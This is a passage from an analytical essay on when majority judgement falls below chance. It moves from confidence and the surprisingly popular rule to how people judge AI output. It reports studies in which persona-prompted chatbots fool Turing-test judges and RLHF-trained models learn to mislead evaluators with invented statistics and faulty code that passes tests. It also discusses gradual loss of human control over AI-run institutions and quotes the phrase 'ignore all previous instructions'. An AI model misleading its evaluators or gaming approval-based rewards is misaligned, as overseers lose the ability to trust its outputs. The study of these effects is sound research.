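On the questions that most people got wrong, the more confident answer was the worst choice in all three tasks. The general-knowledge task had only 13 such questions, so the more confident answer may have done worse than the better member there by chance. For example, someone who is very sure whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney is probably wrong, although someone equally sure whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen is probably right.

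In Koriat's explanation, people answer by drawing on a few clues from a stock they share with everyone else, such as how often they have heard of a city, and they feel confident when those clues agree. If most of the shared clues point to the wrong answer, the people who choose it will have clues that agree, while those who choose the right answer will have mixed clues and feel less sure. Confidence therefore shows how popular an answer is likely to be, and it indicates the truth only when the popular answer is correct.

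These experiments cannot show how common such questions are, because Koriat chose many of the questions for being misleading. When the countries were paired at random, students were right nearly 80 percent of the time. On 78 of the 87 area questions that anyone got wrong, those who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't. On the other nine, they were less confident. Trusting confident people is reasonable overall, but it fails on the questions where a majority is most likely to be wrong.

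Discussion did not help people recognize when most of them were wrong. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse*, had 40 pairs of students compare lines separately and then agree on an answer. On the misleading questions, individuals were right 33 percent of the time but reported an average confidence of 72 percent. Discussion made them less accurate and more confident. When the joint answer was wrong, average confidence rose from 72 to 80 percent. In a second experiment, with true-or-false questions about geography, discussion again improved accuracy when most individuals were right and reduced it when most were wrong.

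This limits the hope that Landemore and Estlund place in discussion. Landemore's example of a logic puzzle still holds, since people can often prove the solution to each other, and Koriat accepts that good arguments can overcome confidence on such tasks. But the students could not prove which of the lines was longer without measuring them. Many political questions are more like the line task than the puzzle, because nobody can demonstrate the effect of an untried policy.

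Misleading questions were also hard to recognise from the answers. Koriat compared easy and misleading geography questions with about the same level of agreement and found that average confidence was 83.9 percent on the easy ones and 80.5 percent on the misleading ones. Even a researcher who knew the answers could not always predict which questions would mislead. He expected most students to miss nine questions, but a slight majority answered correctly on two of them. In The Psychologist's report on the 2012 study, Ralph Hertwig of the University of Basel asked whether any cue could show in advance that a crowd would get a problem wrong.

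### Answers that are more popular than people expect

People's predictions about each other's answers may provide a cue that the majority is wrong. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed asking each person for their own answer and the share of other people they expect to give each answer. The "surprisingly popular" rule then selects the answer that receives more votes than people predicted on average.

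Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it as a large and historic city. The capital is Harrisburg, and those who know this also tend to realise that many others do not. Suppose that 90 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 60 percent say yes given that it isn't. Everyone knows these two figures, but nobody knows for certain which case is real. If people start out thinking the two cases equally likely and then take their own evidence into account, the rule works as follows:

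1. Someone whose evidence suggests yes now gives Philadelphia a probability of $0.9/(0.9+0.6)=0.6$ of being the capital. They predict that $0.6\times90+0.4\times60=78$ percent of people will say yes.
2. Someone whose evidence suggests no gives it a probability of $0.1/(0.1+0.4)=0.2$ and predicts that 66 percent will say yes.
3. Sixty percent of people say yes and 40 percent say no, so the average prediction is $0.6\times78+0.4\times66$, or about 73 percent.
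4. Only 60 percent actually say yes, which is fewer than predicted. "No" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

The same reasoning proves the rule for any question with two options. Let $v_1$ be the share of people who would vote for an answer if it were correct, and $v_0$ the share who would vote for it if it were wrong. Since people vote according to their evidence, $v_1$ is greater than $v_0$. Someone who thinks the answer is correct with probability $q$ predicts that its share will be $q\,v_1+(1-q)\,v_0$, which lies between $v_0$ and $v_1$. The actual share is $v_1$ if the answer is correct, so no prediction can be higher, and $v_0$ if it is wrong, so no prediction can be lower.

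Prelec and colleagues also proved that no method can always find the correct answer from votes and confidence alone, even with unlimited numbers of perfectly rational people. They compared imaginary versions of two capital-city questions, one about Philadelphia, which is not the capital of Pennsylvania, and one about Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital? | Is Columbia the capital? |
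|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Someone who saw only the votes and confidence levels could not tell the two questions apart. Goodin and Estlund's method has a weaker version of this problem, since a vote of 60 to 40 fits two opposite accounts of the voters. Predictions can distinguish the two accounts because they show what people thought would happen if the truth were different.

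The proof's conditions are demanding. The group must be very large, and people's evidence must be independent once the correct answer is fixed. Everyone must also know how the vote would split if each answer were correct, reason by Bayes' rule, and respond honestly. Some departures from these conditions do little harm. For instance, if some people find the prediction too difficult and say 50 percent, the result only moves closer to an ordinary majority vote.

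Even under these conditions, the rule finds only the answer that best fits the group's evidence. It would not have helped the economists of late 2007 in Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, because they had all seen the same misleading figures and none had better information.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. Three groups of students judged whether each American state's largest city was its capital, a task that readily produces misleading questions. Online workers answered 80 trivia questions, dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were malignant, and a group of art professionals and a group of students each estimated the prices of 90 artworks. Overall, the rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority vote. It made 48 percent fewer on state capitals but only 14 percent fewer on trivia, even though the researchers had chosen trivia questions of which the majority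 in a pilot got about half wrong. The workers mostly predicted that answers would split fairly evenly, so the rule had few chances to overturn the majority.

The art professionals resembled a below-chance electorate when they judged expensive works. For a work worth \$100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of valuing it above \$30,000, and the majority had only a 10 percent chance. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote in effect counted this shared knowledge once for each person. The surprisingly popular rule corrected the bias toward low prices by lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from half to about a quarter.

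Later tests were less encouraging. In 2018, Lee, Danileiko and Vi applied the rule to predictions of American football games. According to Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, the rule beat many media commentators when the researchers used only self-described experts, but did worse than a simple majority. Lee, Danileiko and Vi later reported, in *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"*, that a coding error had affected the rule's results for those experts. Rutchick and colleagues registered plans for three further tests before running them. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

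| Predictions | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular rule |
|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all participants | 53.9 | 51.4 |
| The same games, top scorers on a football quiz | 59.0 | 60.2 |
| 110 races in the 2018 US elections, all participants | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| The same races, self-described experts | 77.3 | 71.8 |
| The same races, top scorers on a politics quiz | 79.5 | 82.7 |
| 465 basketball games, mostly keen fans | 65.9 | 67.3 |

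Among people whose knowledge the researchers had tested, the rule beat majority vote by only two or three football games and three or four election races. It did worse in the full football sample and among people who only considered themselves experts. Tests of this size cannot settle much. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, a study with 50 questions and 30 people detected the rule's advantage only 40 percent of the time, even when everyone reasoned perfectly.

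*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) adapts the rule to ranking several options and tests it with 720 online participants. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) applies the rule to combining the answers of language models and proves that, under its assumptions, the original rule is on average less accurate than majority vote. It proposes an inverse version that is more accurate than either.

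Prelec and colleagues say that the rule can also handle questions with no checkable answer, such as what would have happened under a different policy. This is its main attraction for someone worried about below-chance electorates. But nobody can score the rule on such questions, so the experiments offer little evidence that it works there. On gasoline prices, it would have selected the economists' answer only if the public had predicted, on average, that fewer than 26 percent of people would give it. People have also seen opinion polls on many political issues, and if their predictions repeat the polls and match the votes, no answer will be surprisingly popular. If the predictions decide something important, people can cheat by understating the support they expect for their own side. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by rewarding honest answers.

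The same simulations bear on Goodin and Estlund's principle of charity. A majority of 90 percent was right about 90 percent of the time, while a majority of 55 percent did little better than chance, even with many voters. But charity worked in these simulations because the researchers gave the simulated voters evidence that led them to the right answer 75 percent of the time.

### Weighing votes without an answer key

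Someone who knew each voter's competence could correct for errors directly. Suppose options A and B are equally likely to be correct and voters are independent. A vote for A by someone with competence $p$ multiplies the odds in A's favour by $p/(1-p)$, and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best rule gives each vote a weight of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and chooses the option with the larger total. The weight is about 2.20 at a competence of 0.9, zero at 0.5, where a vote carries no information, and negative below 0.5.

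Mulligan's *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century* describes a patient who must choose between two treatments. Four junior doctors are each right 60 percent of the time and a specialist 75 percent. A majority vote of the five is right 73.4 percent of the time, worse than following the specialist alone. If the votes are weighted optimally, the specialist's choice wins unless all four junior doctors oppose it, and accuracy rises to 76.3 percent.

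Mulligan, a philosopher who defends weighted voting as a political system, concludes that competence below one half is no obstacle in principle. A planner who knew that voters were usually wrong could simply choose the option that lost. The difficulty is in knowing it. He believes that voting records can supply the missing knowledge, without anyone having to say which past votes were correct. The procedure he recommends, which Baharad and colleagues developed, has four steps:

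1. Give every voter a provisional competence, such as 0.60.
2. Use these figures and the voting records to calculate how likely each option was to be correct in each past vote.
3. Use those probabilities to estimate each voter's competence again. Voters who often chose the options that now look correct receive higher figures.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

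In his worked example, seven voters take part in 11 simulated elections. Two have a competence of 0.25, two of 0.50, two of 0.75 and one of 0.90. Majority rule picks the correct option in six of the elections. The procedure starts with an estimate of 0.60 for every voter and ends with estimates fairly close to the real figures: 0.36 and 0.18 for the two worst voters, 0.45 and 0.63 for the two who guess, 0.72 and 0.81 for the next two, and 0.99 for the best. Weighted voting based on these estimates gives the two worst voters negative weights and picks the correct option in all 11 elections.

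The procedure relies on the assumption that a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than wrong. Without it, voting records can show which voters tend to agree but not which side is right, because the records are exactly as probable if we replace every competence $p$ with $1-p$ and treat the other option as correct in every election. If Mulligan had started the seven voters at 0.40 instead of 0.60, the procedure would have produced the mirror image of his estimates, with the best voter at 0.01, and picked the wrong option in all 11 elections.

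Mulligan thinks the assumption is safe. He argues that if 130 million people choose A, nobody chooses B, and A is still no more likely to be correct, there is no hope for good political decisions. This again applies the principle of charity, here to the most extreme landslide, where Goodin and Estlund would suspect a shared source. Mulligan recognises the danger in dictatorships, where fear or indoctrination can produce unanimity, but a shared false belief could produce it in a free country too.

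He also says that the procedure would go systematically wrong only if the assumption were false or nearly so, but it can go wrong even when the assumption is true. In the large electorate described earlier, 30 percent of voters have a competence of 0.9 and the rest 0.3, so the majority is nearly always wrong. A unanimous vote would still be more likely right than wrong, because the able voters are so reliable. If the procedure starts with an estimate of 0.60 for everyone, it treats the majority as probably right. It then estimates the weaker voters' competence at about 0.7 and the able voters' at about 0.1, and further repetitions do not correct the mistake.

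The procedure has a different problem if competence depends on the question, because it gives each voter a single figure for all questions. Suppose that a huge electorate is right on 80 percent of questions and wrong on the rest, as in the example used to illustrate Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem. A voter who is always right will agree with the majority only 80 percent of the time, so the procedure would give more weight to a voter who always sides with the majority. It would then repeat the majority's errors on the misleading questions.

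Breaking the tie between the two accounts requires information that does not come from the voters' opinions. Hawthorne argues that the results of past policies could provide it under the right conditions. He imagines a society whose citizens agree on what government is for and vote on their own judgement instead of following a party. They try out policies in test programmes, compare them with what other governments have done, and abandon those that fail. Over time, they could build a record of how often their majorities had chosen well. Hawthorne concedes that this looks unlikely in present-day democracies because they are too divided into factions. Estlund's doubt also remains, since a policy's results seldom show whether the rejected alternative would have done better, and experts may disagree about both the results and the comparison.

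## How well people judge AI systems and their output

Researchers who test how people judge AI output usually know the right answers in advance, such as which chat partner was a machine or which program contains a bug. They can therefore measure competence directly, which nobody can do for most political votes. People beat chance in most of these experiments, but in a few they fall well below it.

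### Telling a chatbot from a person

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. A judge who guesses is right half the time. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the test with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, who took turns as the judge and the person being judged. Each game lasted up to five minutes, and the analysis covers 1,023 games.

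The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B. In some games the researchers told the model only to convince the judge that it was human. In others they also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as weaker comparisons. The table gives the percentage of games in which judges picked the real person.

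| Machine | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no persona | 83.3 | 74.6 | 78.4 |
| ELIZA | 81.7 | 72.6 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 72.3 | 57.9 | 64.5 |
| LLaMA, no persona | 73.6 | 52.9 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA with persona | 54.6 | 35.3 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 30.8 | 24.5 | 27.2 |

Judges mistook GPT-4.5, when prompted to adopt a persona, for the human in about 73 percent of games, so their competence was about 0.27. A majority vote of five independent judges with that competence would be right about 12.6 percent of the time, and a larger panel would be right less often.

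That calculation assumes that every conversation is equally deceptive. In the experiment, each judge held a separate conversation, and 27 percent is the average over all of them. If GPT-4.5 fooled every judge in 73 percent of conversations and nobody in the rest, a panel of any size that read one conversation together would also be right 27 percent of the time.

The persona made most of the difference, since judges usually identified the same model correctly when it had none. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, reanalysed 557 pairs of conversations from the experiment after dropping the shortest. The human judges had been right 68.5 percent of the time against machines without a persona and 39.9 percent against machines with one. GPTZero, a commercial program that looks for statistical patterns typical of AI text, did about equally well with or without a persona.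 The conversations still contained evidence of which witness was the machine, but the judges overlooked it or took it as evidence for the wrong witness.

Judges still did not beat chance when they had more time. Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games, each lasting 15 minutes, with 205 online workers. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. They report that judges failed to beat chance against three systems across all the studies, so GPT-5 was evidently the third.

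### A tendency to call fakes real

People can miss most fakes and still do better than chance overall. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes an earlier version of the test, in which each judge talked to a single witness. Judges called GPT-4 human 54 percent of the time, so they caught it in only 46 percent of games, but they called humans human 67 percent of the time. With equal numbers of people and machines, they would have been right in 56.5 percent of games, and they would have fallen below chance only if they had called the machine human more often than they called people human.

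The same pattern appears with images. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people recognised 58 percent of AI images and 80 percent of real photographs when the pictures showed everyday life, or 69 percent overall. On a harder set of special scenarios, they recognised 40 percent of the AI images but still 79 percent of the photographs, or 59.5 percent overall.

A majority vote would amplify this lean. Suppose that 101 independent people vote on each of the harder images, and that all the photographs are equally difficult, as are all the fakes. The majority would correctly judge almost every photograph but only about 2 percent of the fakes. Its overall accuracy would be about 51 percent, lower than one person's.

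The votes would still contain useful information. About 40 percent of people call an AI image fake, while 21 percent call a photograph fake, so classifying an image as fake whenever more than 30 of the 101 voters called it fake would be right about 98 percent of the time. But setting that cut-off would require images of known origin to learn how people respond to each kind.

### Faces, voices and text

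Accuracy varies a great deal with the material. Kim and Kim (2026) reported the highest accuracy in the recent research, 85.2 percent, in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*. They showed each of 1,664 adults 20 portraits, half of them photographs and half images that ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3 had made in July 2025. More confident people were also more accurate, as Koriat's experiments suggest they will be when most people are right.

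Accuracy also varied with age. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that used the same human data, reports average accuracy of 88.5 percent for people in their twenties and 65.9 percent for those in their sixties. Even the oldest group scored well above chance, and people at every age were about as accurate on real portraits as on fake ones.

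Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found a lower accuracy of 54 percent among 165 people who completed 233 sessions of 20 images each. Pavão chose 120 difficult images, which probably explains much of the gap between the two results. People misjudged some images far more consistently than others, so an average slightly above 50 percent may hide images that most people got wrong.

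Kim and colleagues contrast their high figure with a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, that put human detection of deepfakes close to chance. They suggest that their task was easy because it used clean portraits in equal numbers, and that people may also be learning what AI images look like. A review in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a large cross-country study in which people often performed at or below chance on images, audio and text. Knowing the person in the picture may not help much either. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports that people could not tell ChatGPT's pictures of celebrities from photographs.

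People did score below chance, in the strict sense, on some older AI faces. Kim and Kim recount that observers judged certain synthetic faces, especially white ones, to be human more often than they did real human faces. Miller and colleagues, and Nightingale and Farid before them, linked the realism of white synthetic faces to the large share of white faces in the training photographs. That realism explains why people could not tell synthetic faces from real ones, but not why they judged the synthetic ones to be human more often.

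People find it harder to tell newer AI models' text from human writing. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) had more than 3,800 people read short stories about deception, irony or misunderstanding, each followed by one response from a person and one from an AI model. With GPT-4, participants' sensitivity, a statistic on which zero means chance, was 1.36 when they were asked to pick the AI response and 1.10 when they were asked to pick the human one. With GPT-5, the figures fell to 0.77 and 0.27. A sensitivity of 0.27 corresponds to being right roughly 55 to 58 percent of the time.

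Asking people which of two responses is the AI's is logically the same as asking which is the person's, because knowing one answer gives the other. Yet people did much better against GPT-5 when they were asked to find the AI. Small changes in the wording of a question can thus move competence towards or away from the threshold without changing what people know.

Zhao and colleagues also tested how much evidence of their source the texts contained. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation identified the source 98.3 percent of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5 percent for GPT-5. GPT-5's responses were closer to human writing, but people missed most of the remaining differences. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to identify the human response, it did far worse than chance because it treated length as a sign of a human author, although the longer response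 was usually the machine's.

### Approving wrong answers

People using AI need to know whether an answer is correct more often than they need to know whether a machine wrote it. Developers also rely on people's judgements of answers when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and then adjust the first model until its answers score highly. This method rewards answers that look correct to the raters, so it rewards correct answers as long as the raters can recognise them.

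Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how RLHF affects the people who evaluate a model's answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of several thousand words and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right, and paid them twice as much for a correct decision. In the programming task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it and write their own tests.

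The researchers trained the reading model separately with two different rewards. One imitated the verdicts of people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit. The other came from the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests. They then compared evaluators' verdicts before and after training on 250 questions per task.

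| Task and reward | Evaluators right, before | Evaluators right, after | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 57.1 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, general preferences | 59.2 | 51.8 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, simple tests | 68.7 | 54.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' answers became hardly any more correct. Evaluators ended up below chance overall in one of the three cases, and below chance on wrong answers alone in both reading tasks. With the first reward, a panel of five independent evaluators would have rejected a wrong answer about 67 percent of the time before training and 23 percent afterwards.

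Evaluators' accuracy declined even though they put in as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the models were trained. Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators made more errors, depending on the task, so the decline was not due to a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes fooled people far less often, which suggests that the approval-based reward caused the decline.

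The evaluators' comments show how wrong answers became more persuasive. Before training, the reading model sometimes contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence, and evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the invented evidence included convincing statistics. Faulty programs from the trained model often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The programs were also more tangled, so evaluators could not find the error by reading the code.

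These were small models by current standards, and three minutes is short for a long passage. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' expertise, so their results do not show how specialists would have done. But more time helps only if readers have something to check the text against. Popular Science describes a May 2026 study of tens of thousands of Google's AI-written search summaries, 11 percent of which went beyond what their cited sources supported. Someone who sees only the summaries cannot tell which ones did. Readers who assume that the sources support every summary will be right 89 percent of the time, but they will all be wrong about the same 11 percent, so a majority vote among them will not correct any of those errors.

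According to KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF found that 29 percent of Americans consulted AI about health at least monthly. Of those users, 56 percent felt confident that they could tell true information from false, but the poll did not test whether they could.

### What the public believes about chatbots

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about how chatbots work. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses the full data. About 86 percent knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, but far fewer knew how they do this.

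| Question | Correct answer | Most popular wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text (39%) | Programmers wrote rules (33%) |
| What does it do when you ask it something? | It guesses the next words from learned patterns (28%) | It looks up the exact answer in a database (45%) |
| What does it mean that AI "hallucinates"? | It makes things up (51%) | It creates images in its mind (21%) |

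When asked how AI learns, 61 percent of people were wrong, but the correct answer was still the most popular. By List and Goodin's theorem, a plurality vote in a large electorate with these percentages would get that question right. On the question of what a chatbot does when someone asks it something, the vote would choose the wrong answer, because many more people chose the database than the correct answer. Another 21 percent chose a script of prewritten replies, and 6 percent thought that a person was typing.

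Regular chatbot users did no better, with 27 percent giving the correct answer and 44 percent choosing the database. Non-users were slightly more likely than users to know what a hallucination is, by 52 to 49 percent. Chatbot use has since grown. KSYL reports that 49 percent of Americans had used a chatbot by February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024. In the same survey, the Pew Research Center found that Americans most often thought of chatbots first when they thought of AI, while about one in ten named robots or science fiction.

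*How do people think AI works?* suggests that believing chatbots look up answers in a database leads people to trust them too much, since a database would hold verified facts. That is plausible, but the survey did not measure trust alongside accuracy. A person can be wrong about how a chatbot works and still learn from use which questions it gets wrong. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so the belief is partly right about some of them, although they still compose their replies.

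People's claims to expertise are a poor guide to how well they understand AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, tested Americans' knowledge of AI and asked them to rate it themselves. People with high scores were more worried about the risks and wanted heavier regulation. Those who called themselves advanced or expert tended to share the views of people with low scores.

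Researchers can score survey answers about word prediction as right or wrong, but other common questions about AI have no agreed answer. The polling company Verasight asked 353 American adults whether their main AI assistant had intentions, and 37 percent said yes, 47 percent said no, and 16 percent were unsure (*People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*). Philosophers also disagree about this question, so these answers can't be used to measure competence.

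### When a cue stops working

The table sorts the main experiments by accuracy. Every task had two options, so chance is 50 percent. The last column assumes five independent judges and items of equal difficulty.

| Task | Study | One person right (%) | Majority of five right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real or AI portraits | Kim and Kim | 85.2 | 97 |
| Everyday images | *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | 69.2 | 83 |
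| GPT-4.5, no persona | Jones and Bergen | 64.5 | 76 |
| Images of special scenarios | *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | 59.5 | 67 |
| Programs after training on simple tests | Wen and colleagues | 54.3 | 58 |
| Difficult images | Pavão | 54 | 57 |
| Reading answers after training on general preferences | Wen and colleagues | 51.8 | 53 |
| LLaMA with persona | Jones and Bergen | 43.7 | 38 |
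| Reading answers after training on verdicts | Wen and colleagues | 41.5 | 34 |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | Jones and Bergen | 27.2 | 13 |

In the bottom three rows, people seem to have relied on a cue that used to separate the genuine from the fake and that someone had since copied or optimised. Let $a$ be the probability that the genuine item shows the cue and $b$ the probability that the fake does. A judge compares the two, picks the one that shows the cue, and tosses a coin if both or neither do. That judge's competence is

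$$p=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(a-b)$$

Suppose that 60 percent of people write to a stranger in casual slang but only 30 percent of chatbots do. A judge who talks to one of each, picks the one who uses slang as the person, and guesses at random when both or neither do is right 65 percent of the time. If chatbots use slang as often as people do, the judge is right half the time. The judge does worse than chance only if chatbots use slang more often than people do. If 90 percent of chatbots use it, the judge is right 35 percent of the time.

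An imitation that is only as convincing as the real thing therefore leaves people judging at chance. The reversal requires an imitation that people find more convincing than the real thing. Selecting outputs by people's reactions, or by a stand-in for those reactions, can produce one, and two studies did this. Jones and Bergen tried five prompts with seven models and chose the persona that worked best. Wen and colleagues trained their model through many small adjustments, using a standard method and without trying to deceive the evaluators.

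The judges' explanations fit this account. They cited linguistic style most often, in 27 percent of cases, and many cited a gut feeling. In 61 percent of games they made small talk, which a model can handle easily because it is common in training text. They were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried commands such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, perhaps because the model's persona did not cover such messages. Jones and Bergen caution that the judges who tried these tactics may have been more skilful to begin with. Neither study measured how often the genuine and fake items showed each cue, so this account remains an inference.

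### Feedback and political judgement

A little feedback can raise people's accuracy from below chance to above it. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, people recognised 42.1 percent of AI images on a first test and 55.9 percent on a second, which they took after seeing a few examples. Their accuracy on real photographs also rose, from 77.5 to 81.9 percent, so they had not merely become more likely to call any image AI-generated. If voters were independent and the images equally hard, a large group's majority vote on an AI image would have gone from usually wrong to usually right.

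Other kinds of help have been less effective. Kim and Kim report that neither warnings nor money improved people's detection of deepfake videos in earlier work. They also report that lists of telltale signs may add little, but that practice with feedback sometimes works. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) say that earlier training programmes had mixed results. They found that people with an exceptional memory for faces were better than others at detecting AI-generated faces, which suggests that some of the skill is hard to teach. Pavão saw little improvement when people repeated the test.

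Skill at spotting AI may also go out of date. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more rounds of the test, were better at spotting AI. In the later three-party tests, neither knowledge of the models nor frequent use of chatbots had a consistent effect. Among Zhao and colleagues' participants, frequent users did better against GPT-5, but only when they were told to find the AI response.

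Voters seldom have to decide whether a person or a machine wrote something. The reading task is closer to politics, because voters also have to judge arguments from people who want their approval, and they cannot check every claim. Campaigns apply a similar kind of selection when they test messages and keep the most popular ones. But voters have weeks instead of minutes, hear from opponents who are eager to expose a false claim, and can ask for help. AI can supply some of that help. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to a chatbot taught people as much about political issues as searching the web themselves.

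The experiments also don't measure how often voters fall below one half, because researchers chose the images, personas and questions, often for their difficulty. They show that competence at one kind of question can drop from above one half to below it when only the material changes. The people who improved at spotting AI images could learn from examples with known answers, but voters seldom have such examples for policies.

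## How citizens would judge institutions that run on AI

Citizens regularly decide, if only through the parties they vote for, whether an institution such as a tax office or a court system still serves them or needs changing. If such institutions come to run on AI, most people will be unable to follow how they reach decisions and will have to judge them by visible results, such as whether a payment arrived on time or whether crime went up. An institution is opaque if the people subject to it cannot inspect or follow its workings. The comprehension gap is the distance between what an institution does and what citizens can understand or check.

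Citizens can either keep an institution or change it, so the threshold for voter competence is one half. Keeping it is correct if it serves them, and changing it is correct if it has drifted and now pursues ends they would reject if they understood them. People disagree about what serving citizens involves, but the jury theorem requires only that a standard of correctness exist before the vote.

### States that appear to work well

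Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its institutions without any AI system seizing power. In their account, economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people to function. A state needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so it has reasons to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than elections do, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

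AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens. A government that draws most of its revenue from the profits of AI companies has less reason to care whether citizens can earn a living. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to rentier states, which rely on income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Automated forces might carry out orders that police officers and soldiers would refuse, and better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they start. AI that drafts and interprets laws could also make them too complex for people to use without AI.

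Governments would have ordinary reasons to adopt these systems. AI can process claims quickly and cheaply, and unlike a human official it does not take bribes or build its own following. A state that refused to use it might also fall behind its rivals. So the argument does not require anyone to plan the loss of control.

The scenario that matters most for voters is what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In it, crime and petty corruption fall, tax revenue rises and public services improve. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Citizens find government decisions harder to understand or criticise. Oversight boards still meet, but the decisions are too complex for their members to review without relying on more AI.

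In this scenario, visible results improve while citizens' influence declines, so citizens who judge by results would keep the system. Researchers might not judge it much better. Kulveit and colleagues want to measure how much influence people have lost, but they acknowledge that there is no external reference point for judging how well many institutions serve people. Estlund's complaint that nobody has an answer key for political votes applies here too.

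They add that AI could change the standards by which citizens judge institutions, as well as the evidence they use. People would get more of their news and analysis through AI systems, and AI's influence on culture could change what they want. Citizens could then approve of an institution because their wishes had changed. Regulating AI's influence on culture might not solve this, because it would give the state more power over how citizens understand the world, including the state itself.

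*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) argues that systems built from many AI agents have to be assessed as a whole, because good behaviour by each component does not guarantee a good overall effect. In one of its scenarios, interacting agents in social welfare produce what the paper calls implicit social scoring. A citizen normally meets only one component at a time, so every encounter with a welfare office could go well for someone who would object to what the whole system was doing.

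The argument about states is open to objection, because governments have reasons to look after people besides needing their labour. Retired people do little paid work, yet parties compete hard for their votes, and Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil revenues. A defender could reply that Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and that today's workers support pensions because they expect to retire. Even so, these cases suggest that votes can protect people whose work the state does not need, at least where elections are well established.

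Citizens would also have AI of their own. An assistant that reliably pursued its user's interests could read a thousand-page regulation overnight and point out its flaws. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems is not enough, because each can do what its designers asked while society drifts away from what people want. That is possible, but their scenario depends on the drift being hard to understand, and an assistant that could explain it would remove much of that difficulty. Citizens would then need to tell a truthful assistant from a merely persuasive one, and the experiments on judging AI output give mixed evidence about whether they could.

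The argument also rests on incentives and historical comparisons, not on measurements of a state that has replaced most of its officials with AI. It describes one way good results could mislead voters, but does not show how likely that is.

### Is the comprehension gap widening?

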